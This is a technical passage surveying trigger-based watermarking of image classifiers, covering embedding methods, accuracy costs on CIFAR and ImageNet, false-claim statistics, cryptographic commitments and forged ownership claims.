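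The owner also needs a rule for when to stop fine-tuning, and trigger accuracy alone is a poor one. In a ten-class model, the secret label can be the top prediction with a probability barely above 0.1, so a model can reach 100% trigger accuracy while it has hardly learned some of the triggers. Clean accuracy can also mislead, because two models with 93.4% accuracy could disagree on as many as 13% of test images if they made their mistakes on different images. A customer who depended on particular answers would notice the difference. *An Information Asymmetry Game for Trigger-based DNN Model Watermarking* (2025) sets a stricter condition, which limits the share of test images on which the marked and unmarked models disagree.

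Hu and colleagues argue that the conflict goes deeper than shared weights. A label from $C$ classes can carry at most $\log C$ of information, which is about 3.3 bits for ten classes. If $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the true label and $Y_w$ a secret label chosen independently of it, they prove that

$$I(\hat{Y}; Y_w \mid Y) \le \log C - I(\hat{Y}; Y)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. As the answers become perfectly accurate, the right-hand side falls to zero and leaves no room for the watermark.

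They tested this on CIFAR-10 with 250 rotated photographs from a single class. Clean accuracy fell from 93.83% to 82.52% when all of them had the same wrong label, and to 91.55% when the labels were random. These are large losses for 250 images, but the bound applies only when the model has to express the true label and the secret label through one answer to the same image. It doesn't constrain a network that can tell triggers from ordinary photographs, which is easy with abstract images. In the same study, abstract triggers lowered accuracy only from 94.6% to 94.1%.

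Hu and colleagues' own scheme, TOPMark, avoids the conflict by moving the mark out of the top label. A secret key divides the model's less likely classes into two groups, and the owner assigns each trigger to one of them. A second loss term raises the average probability of the assigned group. Clean accuracy changed by at most 0.3 points on six datasets. The owner still has to train the whole model on a joint loss, and can verify the mark only if the suspect service returns probabilities for several classes.

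### Fine-tuning compared with training from scratch

An owner who hasn't trained the model yet can put the triggers in from the first batch. The loss and the mixture stay the same, and only the starting weights differ. Adi and colleagues compared both routes with an unmarked model of the same 18-layer design:

| Model | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 (%) | Trigger accuracy, CIFAR-10 (%) | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-100 (%) | Trigger accuracy, CIFAR-100 (%) |
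|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 93.42 | 7 | 74.01 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned | 93.65 | 100 | 73.62 | 100 |
| Trained from scratch | 93.81 | 100 | 73.67 | 100 |

Both marked models were slightly more accurate than the unmarked one on CIFAR-10 and slightly less accurate on CIFAR-100. The largest difference was 0.39 points. With 10,000 test images, sampling error is about 0.25 points at 93% accuracy and 0.44 points at 74%, so the table shows no reliable loss from either route or difference between them.

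A recent comparison supports the same conclusion. *T2S* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier watermark, SSW, in fine-tuned and from-scratch versions, with five runs of each. The fine-tuned version was more accurate on CIFAR-10 (89.52% against 89.01%) but less accurate on CIFAR-100 (70.52% against 70.87%). Every marked model had a trigger accuracy of 100%.

These results weaken the claim that fine-tuning inevitably reduces accuracy, at least for small images and networks of this size. They also show that the basic method doesn't depend on fine-tuning. Which approach takes less compute depends on when the owner decides to add a watermark. Including the triggers in the original training adds about 2% more images to each batch. Once the model is finished, fine-tuning takes less compute than retraining only if it needs fewer epochs than the original training. Adi and colleagues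 didn't try to keep fine-tuning short, and used 60 epochs to add a second trigger set to a finished model, as many as in the original training. Watermarks trained in from scratch survive later training better than those added by fine-tuning.

### Entangled watermarks

Simple triggers do little harm to a model's accuracy because the neurons that hold the watermark are largely separate from those used for the main task. This separation also makes the watermark easy to lose. An adversary may train a new model on the protected model's predictions for ordinary photographs. Those photographs rarely activate the watermark neurons, so the new model learns the main task without the watermark.

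Jia and colleagues responded with a loss that forces the network to process triggers and ordinary images in similar ways. Their triggers follow the content design, for instance a "1" with a white square and the label "9". During training they compare how the network represents these triggers and genuine images of the target class. The comparison uses the soft nearest neighbour loss:

$$S = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log \frac{\sum_{j \ne i,\; g_j = g_i} e^{-\|x_i - x_j\|^2/\tau}}{\sum_{k \ne i} e^{-\|x_i - x_k\|^2/\tau}}$$

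Here $x_i$ is the list of values a layer produces for image $i$, $g_i$ indicates whether the image is a trigger or a genuine member of the target class, and $\tau$ controls how quickly an image's influence fades with distance. The fraction is the share of an image's neighbours that belong to its own group.

With $\tau = 1$, an image with one neighbour from its own group and two from the other, all at a squared distance of 1, has a fraction of 1/3 and contributes $\log 3 \approx 1.10$. If the two images from the other group move to a squared distance of 9, the fraction rises to almost 1 and the contribution drops to about 0.0007. A high value therefore means the network mixes the groups together.

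The full objective subtracts this quantity, summed over the layers $l$, from the cross-entropy:

$$L = H - \kappa \sum_l S_l$$

Lowering $L$ raises $S$, which pushes the triggers and the genuine images together inside the network, and $\kappa$ controls how strongly. Jia and colleagues train on several ordinary batches with $\kappa$ at zero, then on one batch of triggers and genuine target-class images with $\kappa$ above zero, and repeat. They train the network from its initial weights, so this design doesn't rely on fine-tuning either.

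Jia and colleagues subtracted from trigger accuracy the rate at which unmarked models gave the same label. In models trained on the protected model's answers, entangled triggers averaged 38.39%, compared with 5.77% for triggers learned with cross-entropy alone. Clean accuracy was 0.81 points lower on average. A deeper network trained on pictures of clothing lost the most, more than three points. On CIFAR-10, the mark was weak even in the protected model, at 25.74%.

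Later studies disagree about how much the watermark reduces accuracy. Mei and colleagues measured a drop of 0.90 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.16 on CIFAR-100. Hu and colleagues found drops of 3.1 and 6.4 points on the same datasets, and of 14.2 points on Caltech-101, a set of larger photographs. Part of the difference may come from $\kappa$ and the other settings, since Jia and colleagues showed that adjusting them to strengthen the watermark lowers clean accuracy.

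Wen and colleagues tie the watermark to the main task in a different way. They build each trigger from two training photographs of different classes, either placed in opposite corners of a larger image or blended together, and label it as a third class. They also switch off a random part of the network's weights at each training step, so that no small group of neurons can hold the watermark alone. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, clean accuracy stayed within about 0.3 points of the unmarked model. On TinyImageNet it rose from 65.98% to more than 69%, which they attribute to the random switching. The unmarked model was trained without the switching, so the comparison doesn't isolate the triggers' effect on accuracy.

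### Rehearsing the theft

Mei and colleagues optimise the watermark directly to survive in a copied model. Their method, T2S, simulates the theft while embedding the watermark and uses the simulated copy's mistakes on the triggers to correct the protected model.

The owner first needs two models. One is an unmarked classifier, which becomes the simulated copy. The other is a marked model trained on the joint mixture in the usual way. Mei and colleagues trained each for 40 epochs. They then alternate between two steps. In the first, the copy, with weights $\theta_S$, learns to imitate the protected model, with weights $\theta_P$, on a batch of ordinary images:

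$$\theta_S' = \theta_S - \eta \, \frac{\partial L_{\text{copy}}(\theta_P, \theta_S)}{\partial \theta_S}$$

$L_{\text{copy}}$ measures how far apart the two models' probabilities are, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The copy never trains on the triggers, so it can pick up the watermark only through the protected model's answers to ordinary images. In the second step, the owner computes the copy's cross-entropy on the triggers, $L_W$, and updates the protected model:

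$$\theta_P \leftarrow \theta_P - \mu \left( \frac{\partial L_W(\theta_S')}{\partial \theta_S'} \cdot \frac{\partial \theta_S'}{\partial \theta_P} + \alpha \, \frac{\partial L_D}{\partial \theta_P} \right)$$

$L_D$ is the protected model's cross-entropy on ordinary images, $\alpha$ sets its importance, and $\mu$ is a second learning rate. Mei and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 50 for CIFAR-10 and 15 for CIFAR-100. The product in the brackets estimates how a change in the protected model would alter the copy's outputs on the triggers after one round of imitation. The copy's new weights already depend on a gradient, so computing the product means differentiating that gradient, which is slow and takes a lot of memory.

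On CIFAR-10, models watermarked with T2S had a clean accuracy of 89.54%, compared with 90.05% for unmarked models. Mei and colleagues trained new models on the protected model's top labels alone. These copies gave the secret label on 97.56% of the triggers, compared with 0.60% for entangled watermarks and none for the "TEST"-style content design. On CIFAR-100, the T2S copies did so on 68.68%. The simulated copy had the same architecture and training data as the protected model, but trigger accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still at least 80% when the real copy used a different type of network and learned from full probabilities.

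Rehearsal adds three epochs to the 40 of ordinary embedding, but each one takes a lot of time or memory. On a graphics card with 24 GB of memory, one epoch on CIFAR-10 took 425 seconds and 4.9 GB with batches of 100 images, or 137 seconds and 17.6 GB with batches of 1,000. Three epochs therefore take about 21 minutes with the smaller batches or 7 minutes with the larger ones, plus the time to train the two starting models. An owner who already has a finished classifier can use it as the starting point for both, but trigger accuracy is then slightly lower.

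Unlike the basic method, T2S depends on fine-tuning. When Mei and colleagues started both models from random weights, training stalled on CIFAR-10 at 36.47% clean accuracy and 23% trigger accuracy after 30 epochs.

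## How trigger responses become evidence of ownership

When a suspect model's trigger accuracy is above the decision threshold, the owner claims that the model is a copy. The claim is convincing only if an unmarked model would almost never reach the threshold and the owner can prove that the trigger set existed before the dispute.

### The probability of a false claim

Suppose the owner drew each secret label at random from $c$ classes. An unmarked model then matches any given label with probability $1/c$. With $K$ triggers, the number of matches $M$ follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of at least $m$ matches is

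$$\Pr(M \ge m) = \sum_{j=m}^{K} \binom{K}{j} \left(\frac{1}{c}\right)^{j} \left(1-\frac{1}{c}\right)^{K-j}$$

This is the false-claim probability, the chance that an innocent model passes a test requiring $m$ matches. For 100 triggers, the formula gives these minimum numbers of matches:

| False-claim probability below | 10 classes | 100 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16 | 4 | 2 |
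| 0.1% | 21 | 6 | 3 |
| One in a trillion ($2^{-40}$) | 37 | 15 | 8 |

With 100 triggers and ten classes, an unmarked model matches about ten triggers by chance, so 16 matches are weak evidence of ownership and 37 are overwhelming. With 1,000 classes, it matches 0.1 triggers on average, so eight matches are enough to rule out chance. An exact copy of the marked model passes easily in both cases because it matches nearly all the triggers.

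An owner who wants to know how many triggers to prepare can use Hoeffding's inequality. It limits the probability that the average of $K$ independent results exceeds its expected value by $t$ or more:

$$\Pr\left(\frac{M}{K} \ge \frac{1}{c} + t\right) \le e^{-2Kt^2}$$

Adi and colleagues accept a claim if the suspect model misses at most a small share $\varepsilon$ of the triggers. The required trigger accuracy is therefore $1-\varepsilon$, which exceeds the chance level by $t = 1 - \varepsilon - 1/c$. To keep the false-claim probability below $2^{-n}$, the exponent $2Kt^2$ must be at least $n \ln 2$, which gives

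$$K \ge \frac{n \ln 2}{2\,(1 - \varepsilon - 1/c)^2}$$

For $n = 40$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this comes to 22 images with 10 classes and 18 with 1,000. Hoeffding's inequality overestimates the number needed, and the exact binomial formula gives 15 for 10 classes. The 100 images that Adi and colleagues used are more than enough in either case.

The preprint of their paper incorrectly gives the minimum trigger set size as $n \ln 2$ divided by $1/c + \varepsilon - 1$, which is negative for any sensible $\varepsilon$. With ten classes and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the denominator is −0.8 and the minimum is about −35 images, which every trigger set exceeds. Reversing the sign doesn't fix the formula, because it also lacks the square and the factor of two in Hoeffding's inequality. With two classes, the reversed formula gives 70 images, while the inequality requires 87.

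Requiring 90% trigger accuracy is stricter than necessary. With 100 triggers and ten classes, 37 matches are enough to bring the false-claim probability below one in a trillion. A lower threshold can still identify a stolen copy after fine-tuning has weakened its watermark.

### Whether unmarked models answer at random

Adi and colleagues assume that a model labels an image at random if the image has no true label. *ChainMarks* (Choi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to this assumption by feeding 10 million random inputs to an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. The network put 99.62% of the inputs in one class and none in five of the ten classes. A network trained on CIFAR-100 put 94.33% of the inputs in one class and none in 49 of the 100 classes.

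When a model gives every trigger the same answer, the risk of a false ownership claim depends on how the owner assigned the labels. If all 100 triggers share one target class, the model matches either all of them or none. With ten classes and a randomly drawn target, the false-claim probability is then 10%, and adding more triggers doesn't lower it. If the owner instead draws a label at random for each trigger, the model matches about ten of the 100.

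*Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* gives a general argument for calculating the probability of a false ownership claim. If the owner draws each trigger's label uniformly and independently from $c$ classes, the label matches the model's answer with probability $1/c$, whatever that answer is. Because the randomness comes from the owner's labels, the binomial formula holds even for a model that always gives the same answer. The experiments agree with the formula, using 36,000 trials on each of four datasets with trigger sets that the tested model had never learned. With 50 triggers and ten classes, a test at the 1% level requires at least 11 matches and has an exact false-claim probability of 0.935%. The measured rates were 0.925% on handwritten digits and 0.966% on pictures of clothing.

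In 2021, Lukas and colleagues tested 11 watermarking schemes to measure how often unmarked models match a watermark by chance, because none of the papers they surveyed explained how to set a decision threshold. For each scheme they generated 100 keys of 100 bits. In trigger designs, each key is a set of 100 images. They checked the keys against 30 unmarked CIFAR-10 models and 20 publicly available ImageNet models with different architectures, then fitted a normal distribution to the number of matches. They set the threshold at the number of matches that an unmarked model would exceed 5% of the time.

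| Trigger design | Threshold, CIFAR-10 (%) | Threshold, ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract images, random labels | 15.0 | 0.66 |
| Unrelated images, one target class | 14.9 | 0.74 |
| Content, one target class | 7.2 | 0.18 |
| Noise, one target class | 48.7 | 2.3 |
| Frontier stitching, correct labels | 53.3 | 71.6 |

For abstract images, the measurements are almost what random guessing would produce. Under a normal approximation to the binomial distribution, the 5% point is 14.9% for ten classes and 0.62% for 1,000. The content design falls below chance, probably because unmarked models still recognise the object under the added pattern. The noise design is far above chance on CIFAR-10, probably because an unmarked model that assigns most noisy images to one class will sometimes assign them to the target class.

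Frontier stitching has the highest thresholds here because its triggers are correctly labelled. Lukas and colleagues also point out that training an independent model to resist adversarial examples raises the model's score on these triggers, even though the model was not stolen.

The ImageNet threshold of 0.66% for abstract images is too low. With 100 triggers, trigger accuracy can only be a whole-number percentage, so a single match exceeds the threshold. A model that guesses at random among 1,000 classes gets at least one match 9.5% of the time, nearly twice the intended 5%. The normal distribution fits poorly when the expected number of matches is 0.1, and the exact formula requires two matches.

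### How strict the threshold should be

A false-claim probability of 5% is suitable for comparing watermarking schemes in a laboratory, but it's a weak basis for accusing someone of theft. An owner who tests 100 independent models at this level should expect to wrongly flag about five. If one in 100 tested services runs a copy and the test always catches it, about five out of six accused operators will be innocent. At a false-claim probability of one in a trillion, the owner could test a million services with only about one chance in a million of accusing anyone wrongly.

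A few dozen models are too few to establish such small probabilities. Lukas and colleagues had 2,000 combinations of key and model for ImageNet, but all came from the same 20 models, so anything much rarer than one in 1,000 has to be extrapolated from the fitted curve. Choi and colleagues applied the same method at stricter levels and found that it broke down for the noise and content designs on CIFAR-10, and for all four older designs on CIFAR-100. For example, if unmarked models average 10% on the noise design's triggers, a threshold of 48.7% implies a standard deviation of about 23.5 percentage points. At a false-claim probability of one in 100,000, the required trigger accuracy would then be about 110%, which no copy can reach. An owner who draws labels at random can avoid the problem by using the binomial formula, which doesn't require any unmarked models.

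Neither party to the dispute is neutral, so someone else should choose the threshold. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, give this task to a judge, who trains models and generates a trigger set before hearing any claim. Setting the threshold at the highest trigger accuracy among independent models catches most thieves but puts innocent developers at risk. Setting it at the lowest trigger accuracy among known copies protects the innocent, but a thief can more easily stay below it. Liu and colleagues consider an average over both groups the most sensible choice in practice. Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *FIT-Print*, also rely on a trusted verifier and note that mature legal provisions for one don't yet exist.

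### Commitments published before a dispute

Anyone can fabricate evidence of owning a finished model. A dishonest claimant sends it 100 arbitrary images, records the answers, and presents the images with those answers as a secret trigger set, so the trigger accuracy is 100%. For ten classes, the binomial formula gives a false-claim probability of $10^{-100}$, but the number is meaningless because the claimant chose the labels after seeing the answers.

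Adi and colleagues prevent this with cryptographic commitments. The owner computes a short string from a secret and a random number, then publishes the string. Nobody can work out the secret from it, and the owner can't later show that it came from a different secret. The string can be computed with a cryptographic hash function, which turns any file into a short string in such a way that finding another file with the same string is infeasible in practice. The random number is essential when the secret is a label. CIFAR-10 has only ten labels, so without the random number an outsider could hash all ten and see which one matches.

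Their scheme consists of three algorithms:

1. KeyGen creates the trigger images and their labels and commits to each image and each label separately. The images, labels and random numbers form a secret marking key, and the commitments form a public verification key.
2. Mark embeds the trigger set in the model, by fine-tuning or by training from scratch.
3. Verify takes both keys and the suspect model. It checks that every trigger label is false, that the commitments open to these images and labels, and that the model gives the secret label on all but a share $\varepsilon$ of the triggers.

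The owner has to publish the verification key before a dispute, for example on a blockchain or another public record with reliable timestamps. It is safest to do this before releasing the model, because a customer with access could otherwise record the model's outputs and publish them as a key first.

Timestamps also settle the case of a thief who embeds a second watermark in a stolen copy. Both trigger sets work on the copy, so Liu and colleagues have the judge compare the dates of the commitments. The thief's date can be earlier only if the thief had the model before the owner registered it. An owner who never registered anything doesn't have this protection, even with perfect trigger accuracy.

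### Proving ownership without revealing the triggers

Verify is safe only if the judge is honest, because it exposes the marking key. Adi and colleagues warn that anyone who knows the triggers can retrain the model on them to remove the mark, so a trigger set cannot be reused once the owner has revealed it. *Knowledge-Free Black-Box Watermark and Ownership Proof for Image Classification Neural Networks* (2022) criticises black-box schemes for the same reason. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) adds that disclosure also helps an adversary forge the mark.

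The simplest remedy is to embed several trigger sets and reveal one per dispute. The number of sets is limited because each additional one takes up capacity and eventually lowers the model's accuracy.

Adi and colleagues also sketch a remedy without that limit, based on a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The owner would prove that they know triggers and labels that fit the published commitments, and that the model gives the secret label on enough of those triggers. The difficulty is checking that the labels are false, because a person has to look at the images to do it.

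The owner can show that enough triggers have false labels by revealing part of the trigger set. For $n = 40$, the owner commits to 160 triggers. A hash of all the commitments then picks about half of them to open, so the owner cannot choose which ones people inspect. Any correctly labelled image would have an even chance of being opened, and the probability that 40 of them would all stay hidden is only $2^{-40}$. At least half of the 80 or so hidden triggers therefore almost certainly have false labels, and the owner embeds only the hidden triggers. Opening the others does no harm because the images are unrelated to one another.

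Adi and colleagues left an efficient version of this proof as an open problem. *ZKROWNN* (2023) was the first complete implementation of a zero-knowledge ownership proof for neural networks. After a one-time setup, the owner generates a proof that any third party can check with a public key, exchanging only a few kilobytes of data. The system handles a mark read from a hidden layer rather than a trigger set with secret labels. It also assumes that the owner follows the protocol honestly, which is an unsafe assumption in a lawsuit because the claimant has an obvious reason to cheat.

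Neither construction fits the usual black-box dispute very well. To prove something about a model's answers, the owner has to run the model inside the proof, which requires its weights. In Adi and colleagues' protocol, both parties have the model. If the suspect model runs behind an internet service, the owner has to send it the actual trigger images, and the operator can keep them. Zero-knowledge proofs can hide the triggers from the judge and the public, but not from the operator, whose model has to classify them.

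### Forged claims prepared in advance

Commitments stop claimants from copying a model's answers after the fact, but Liu and colleagues showed that a claimant can still cheat by predicting the answers. Some adversarial examples fool many independently trained models in the same way. A dishonest claimant can prepare such images, commit to the wrong labels that most models will give, and wait for somebody else to release a model. The commitment is genuine and predates the victim's model, so comparing the dates favours the claimant.

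The claimant needs no access to the victim's model, only data similar to its training data. In realistic configurations, these claims succeeded against every scheme that Liu and colleagues tested, including the one by Adi and colleagues. The targeted models were trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, apart from the one behind Amazon's image-recognition service, Rekognition.

Adi and colleagues proved that nobody could prepare a false ownership claim, but their proof assumes that an accurate model correctly classifies nearly all images that have a true label and answers at random on all others. Adversarial examples break the first assumption, since each has a true label that most models miss in the same way. The binomial formula for chance matches fails too, because the claimant didn't draw the labels at random. A judge who sees only the finished list of images and labels can't tell how the claimant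 chose the labels.

Fingerprinting is vulnerable to a similar attack. A fingerprint identifies a model by behaviour it already has, so the owner doesn't embed anything. Shao and colleagues constructed unusually easy images, which independent models classify with the same high confidence, and used them to make unrelated models look alike. For one fingerprinting method on dog photographs, the measured distance between the claimant's model and an independent one fell from 0.131 to 0.093. Real copies had an average distance of 0.108, so the independent model now appeared closer to the claimant's model than the average copy did.

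Shao and colleagues respond by fixing the expected result in advance. The owner chooses a signature, a list of values that are each 1 or −1, and adjusts the test images until the protected model's outputs reproduce it. To support an accusation, a suspect model must reproduce that signature, not just behave similarly to the protected model. In their tests, the method flagged every reused model and no independent ones.

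### Triggers derived from a secret key

Recent watermarks leave the claimant as little choice as possible over trigger images and labels. In Choi and colleagues' scheme, the owner hashes a secret key to produce the last trigger image, which looks like random noise. Hashing that image gives the one before it, and so on back to the first. The labels are the digits of the owner's digital signature written in base $c$, with each digit standing for a class. A claimant who adjusts an image to get a particular prediction breaks the chain, because the image no longer equals the hash of the next one. Choi and colleagues report that forged evidence worked against all four older designs they tested, including one that uses abstract images, but not against the chain.

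Because hashing works in only one direction, the chain also lets the owner reveal the first 20 triggers in one dispute without giving away the twenty-first. Choi and colleagues require 14 matches out of 20. With ten classes and random labels, the chance of a false claim is about two in ten billion.

Their threshold for the full chain is much less convincing. They calculate that requiring 14 matches out of 100 on CIFAR-10 gives a forger who guesses less than a one in ten million chance of success. The binomial formula gives 12.4%. Their calculation sets the expected number of matches at exactly ten, which is correct only if the class the model gives to nearly every noise image appears ten times among the forger's labels. A random signature often contains that class 14 times or more, and the forger then passes. Under the binomial formula, reducing the chance to one in ten million requires 29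 matches.

*Defending Against Ambiguity Attacks* (2026) tests whether an adversary who obtains revealed triggers can present them to a second verifier as their own. With two earlier schemes that link their triggers to one another, the replayed evidence passed at the same rates as the original, verifying 98% and 100% of trigger groups on CIFAR-10. The test assumes that the second verifier accepts old evidence. A verifier who checks the dates of commitments or keeps a record of revealed triggers would have grounds to reject it.

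The new scheme generates fresh triggers for every verification. The owner mixes two ordinary photographs in six ways to make a group of six images. For each image, a hash of the secret key and the image's average colours determines the positions of 16 white pixels, and the sum of their coordinates determines the label. A group passes only if the model gives the right label to all six images. With the correct key, every group passed on four of the five datasets and 96% passed on the fifth.

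Forgers who knew the method but had to guess the pixel positions never passed more than one group in eight. Forgers who had 15 positions right and the last one off by one pixel did better, though still clearly worse than the owner. The experiments didn't include an adversary who adapts each guess to the model's previous answers. A more basic limitation is that the mark is in an add-on that the owner leaves switched off in normal service, so the owner can't recognise a copy of the service model that lacks the add-on.

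*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) places a small circuit beside the classifier to check digital signatures. The owner signs each trigger image with a secret key. If a query comes with a valid signature, the circuit replaces the classifier's answer with the secret label. With valid signatures, trigger accuracy was 100% on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Without them, it was 14% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet, which is consistent with chance. An outsider who has seen many valid triggers can't make a new one without forging a signature.

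Ngo and colleagues also gave 100 simulated customers different secret labels for the same 100 images, so that a leaked copy would identify the customer who leaked it. When they checked one customer's copy against another customer's labels, the highest accuracy was 23% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on ImageNet. For the closest of the 4,950 pairs of customers, the binomial formula predicts about 22 or 23 matching labels on CIFAR-10 and two or three on ImageNet, so the results are what random labels would produce. The watermark doesn't carry over to a model that an adversary trains on the protected model's answers. The proof that the watermark survives changes to the classifier assumes that whoever holds the copy leaves the signature circuit intact.

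Deriving triggers from a key doesn't stop a claimant from trying many keys and keeping the best one. At a false-claim probability of 5%, a forger needs to try about 20 keys to find one that works on a given model, and at one in a trillion, about a trillion keys. A forger who prepares a claim before having the victim's model can still test keys on other models, since models trained on similar data often make similar mistakes. This is another reason to require a false-claim probability far below 5%, which the owner can still easily meet as long as the copy matches most of the triggers.

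### Queries through someone else's service

All of this assumes that the suspect service answers the owner's queries normally, but its operator may refuse images that don't look like ordinary customer photographs, answer them at random, or limit the number of queries. Query limits do little because a few dozen triggers are enough. Filtering works only if it is thorough. If an exact copy has ten classes and the filter blocks 60 of 100 triggers, the other 40 still match, which is more than the 37 needed to claim a one-in-a-trillion probability of coincidence. With 1,000 classes, the owner needs only eight matches.

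A service can also return too little information. Trigger accuracy needs only the top label, but the method by Shao and colleagues normally uses the model's raw scores, and TOPMark needs probabilities for several classes. Even the top label is useless if the service replaces it with a broader category, such as "vehicle" for both cars and trucks, or if the operator has adapted the copy to a different task. When Adi and colleagues moved marked models to a new dataset, they kept the original output layer and put it back for verification, which an owner without access to the weights can't do.

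## What embedding costs on large datasets

When Adi and colleagues fine-tuned their CIFAR classifiers to give secret labels to 100 abstract images, the models lost at most 0.39 points of clean accuracy. On ImageNet, three studies published between 2018 and 2022 reported losses from 0.13 points to more than 35, but they used very different training methods.

### Three measurements on ImageNet

The largest losses come from Wang and colleagues, who needed a competitor for their add-on network. They chose the content design, in which every trigger carries a visible pattern and the same false label. Using the public toolbox that Lukas and colleagues had released, they embedded it in six networks already trained on ImageNet:

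| Network | Clean accuracy before (%) | Clean accuracy after (%) | Embedding loss (points) | Trigger accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 26.2 | 30.3 | 100 |
| VGG16 | 71.6 | 45.6 | 26.0 | 100 |
| ResNet-18 | 70.0 | 43.3 | 26.7 | 82.9 |
| SqueezeNet | 58.1 | 22.7 | 35.4 | 100 |
| DenseNet | 74.6 | 51.8 | 22.8 | 100 |
| Inception | 77.4 | 52.5 | 24.9 | 97.1 |
| Mean | 68.0 | 40.4 | 27.6 | 96.7 |

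Wang and colleagues report that each marked network lost more than 41% of its original accuracy. Even the most accurate one misclassifies almost half of its test images, so no owner could sell it. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning on poisoned data isn't ready to protect models in real use.

The same paper also tested a method based on passport layers, extra layers that work properly only with secret weights. It reached 100% trigger accuracy and reduced classification accuracy less, from 56.3% to 49.9% for AlexNet and from 68.3% to 65.5% for ResNet-18.

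A year earlier, Lukas and colleagues had embedded 11 schemes, including the content design, in ResNet-50, a 50-layer network. Most lowered accuracy on ImageNet by about one percentage point. The exception was DeepSigns, a white-box scheme that writes its message into the values of a hidden layer, which lowered accuracy by more than three points.

DeepSigns is also harder to embed on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, Lukas and colleagues could spread the message over all ten classes, as the method's designers intended. On ImageNet, accuracy kept falling during training whenever they used more than one class, even after an extensive search for better settings. They got it to work by using a single class and alternating two ordinary batches with one watermark batch. This supports Wang and colleagues' complaint that fine-tuning on ImageNet takes skill, although the evidence comes from a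 white-box watermark.

Adi and colleagues reported the smallest loss. They trained an 18-layer network from scratch with the trigger set included, and its clean accuracy was 66.51%, compared with 66.64% for the unmarked model. Top-5 accuracy rose from 87.11% to 87.21%. With 50,000 test images, sampling error is about 0.2 points at this accuracy, so neither difference is meaningful. A loss of one point, as in most of the ResNet-50 results, is about five times the sampling error, so it is probably real.

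Adi and colleagues trained for only 30 epochs to save computing time, which left both models slightly below the accuracy that others report for this network. They also didn't embed a trigger set in a finished ImageNet model, so their result provides little evidence about how embedding by fine-tuning affects accuracy. They did continue training the marked model on ordinary ImageNet images at a low learning rate, and its clean accuracy was then 66.62%, so fine-tuning an ImageNet model is not harmful in itself.

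### Why the losses differ

The table below compares the training settings. The trigger shares are estimates from the published numbers of triggers, repetitions and training images.

| | Wang and colleagues, content design | Lukas and colleagues, abstract images | Adi and colleagues, abstract images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Trained | Trained | Random |
| Learning rate | Not stated | 0.001 or 0.0001 | 0.1, falling to 0.001 |
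| Training length | Not stated | Until the loss on the triggers stopped improving | 30 epochs |
| Triggers as a share of training images | Not stated | About 10% | About 0.8% |
| Embedding loss (points) | 27.6 | About 1 | 0.13 |

The choice of network can't explain the gap, because ResNet-18 lost 26.7 points in one study and 0.13 in another. Batch normalisation is also an unlikely cause. AlexNet, VGG16 and SqueezeNet don't use it in their standard forms, and they lost 30.6 points on average, compared with 24.8 for the other three networks. Lack of spare capacity doesn't fit the results either, since AlexNet has about 50 times as many weights as SqueezeNet, yet both lost more than 30 points.

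The trigger design is a more plausible cause, but the content design lowered accuracy by only about one point when Lukas and colleagues embedded it with the same toolbox. The remaining possible cause is the settings that Wang and colleagues don't state for this experiment.

One of these is the learning rate. Wang and colleagues trained their add-on network with Adam, a version of gradient descent that rescales each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients. With a gradient of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001, plain gradient descent changes a weight by 0.00001, while Adam changes it by about 0.001, 100 times as much. Larger updates help when training starts from random weights, but they can quickly overwrite what a trained model has learned. If they used the same setting for the content design, it could account for much of the damage.

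The share of triggers matters too, especially when they all have the same label. Early in fine-tuning, a model can lower its loss by raising the target class's score for every image, so it assigns ordinary photographs to that class until it learns to recognise the trigger pattern. If triggers are only 1% of the images, training on the ordinary photographs corrects this quickly. Wang and colleagues trained the add-on network on 5,000 ordinary images and 5,000 triggers. The same mixture would be far riskier for an ImageNet classifier, because it would contain only about five ordinary images per class.

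To speed up embedding on ImageNet, Lukas and colleagues repeated each of their 100 abstract images 1,000 times. In their main setup, the owner holds two thirds of the training data, about 854,000 images, so the 100,000 repeated triggers make up about 10% of the mixture. That is roughly 13 times the share Adi and colleagues used, and it may be one reason for the larger loss.

They also kept the fine-tuning short. They checked the loss on the triggers every 200 batches and stopped after five checks without improvement. Five checks cover 1,000 batches. With 64 images per batch, a size they mention for the entangled design, that is 64,000 images, or 5% of the ImageNet training set. The entangled design needed about 100,000 images. Fine-tuning for many epochs at an unsuitable learning rate would give the model far more time to drift.

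The ResNet-18 result is further evidence of poor settings. The model's clean accuracy fell by 26.7 points, yet it learned only 82.9% of the triggers. If the only problem had been that the watermark and the main task competed for the same weights, a model that lost this much accuracy should have learned all the triggers.

The measurement may also be flawed. Wang and colleagues give two different accuracies for each unmarked network and don't explain the difference. Inception scores 77.4% in the test of the content design and 67.0% in the test of the add-on network, and the means over all six networks are 68.0% and 64.3%. They may have resized or cropped the test images differently. If they did this between the measurements before and after embedding, it would inflate the measured loss of accuracy, although probably not by 27.6 points.

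Researchers also report very different accuracy losses for a rival's scheme on small datasets. Hu and colleagues found that MEA-Defender, a 2024 watermark whose triggers combine photographs from two classes, lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 17.7 points, while Yang and colleagues measured a drop of 0.9 points. On CIFAR-100, the two groups measured drops of 15.7 and 1.05 points, respectively. Both were comparing it with their own methods, so neither had much reason to tune it carefully.

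The losses Wang and colleagues measured are therefore best read as what can happen when fine-tuning to embed a watermark goes wrong on ImageNet. An owner who checked clean accuracy during training would have noticed the damage and lowered the learning rate. For a trigger set embedded with reasonable care, a one-point loss is a better estimate, though it rests mainly on one study and one network.

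### Results from 2026

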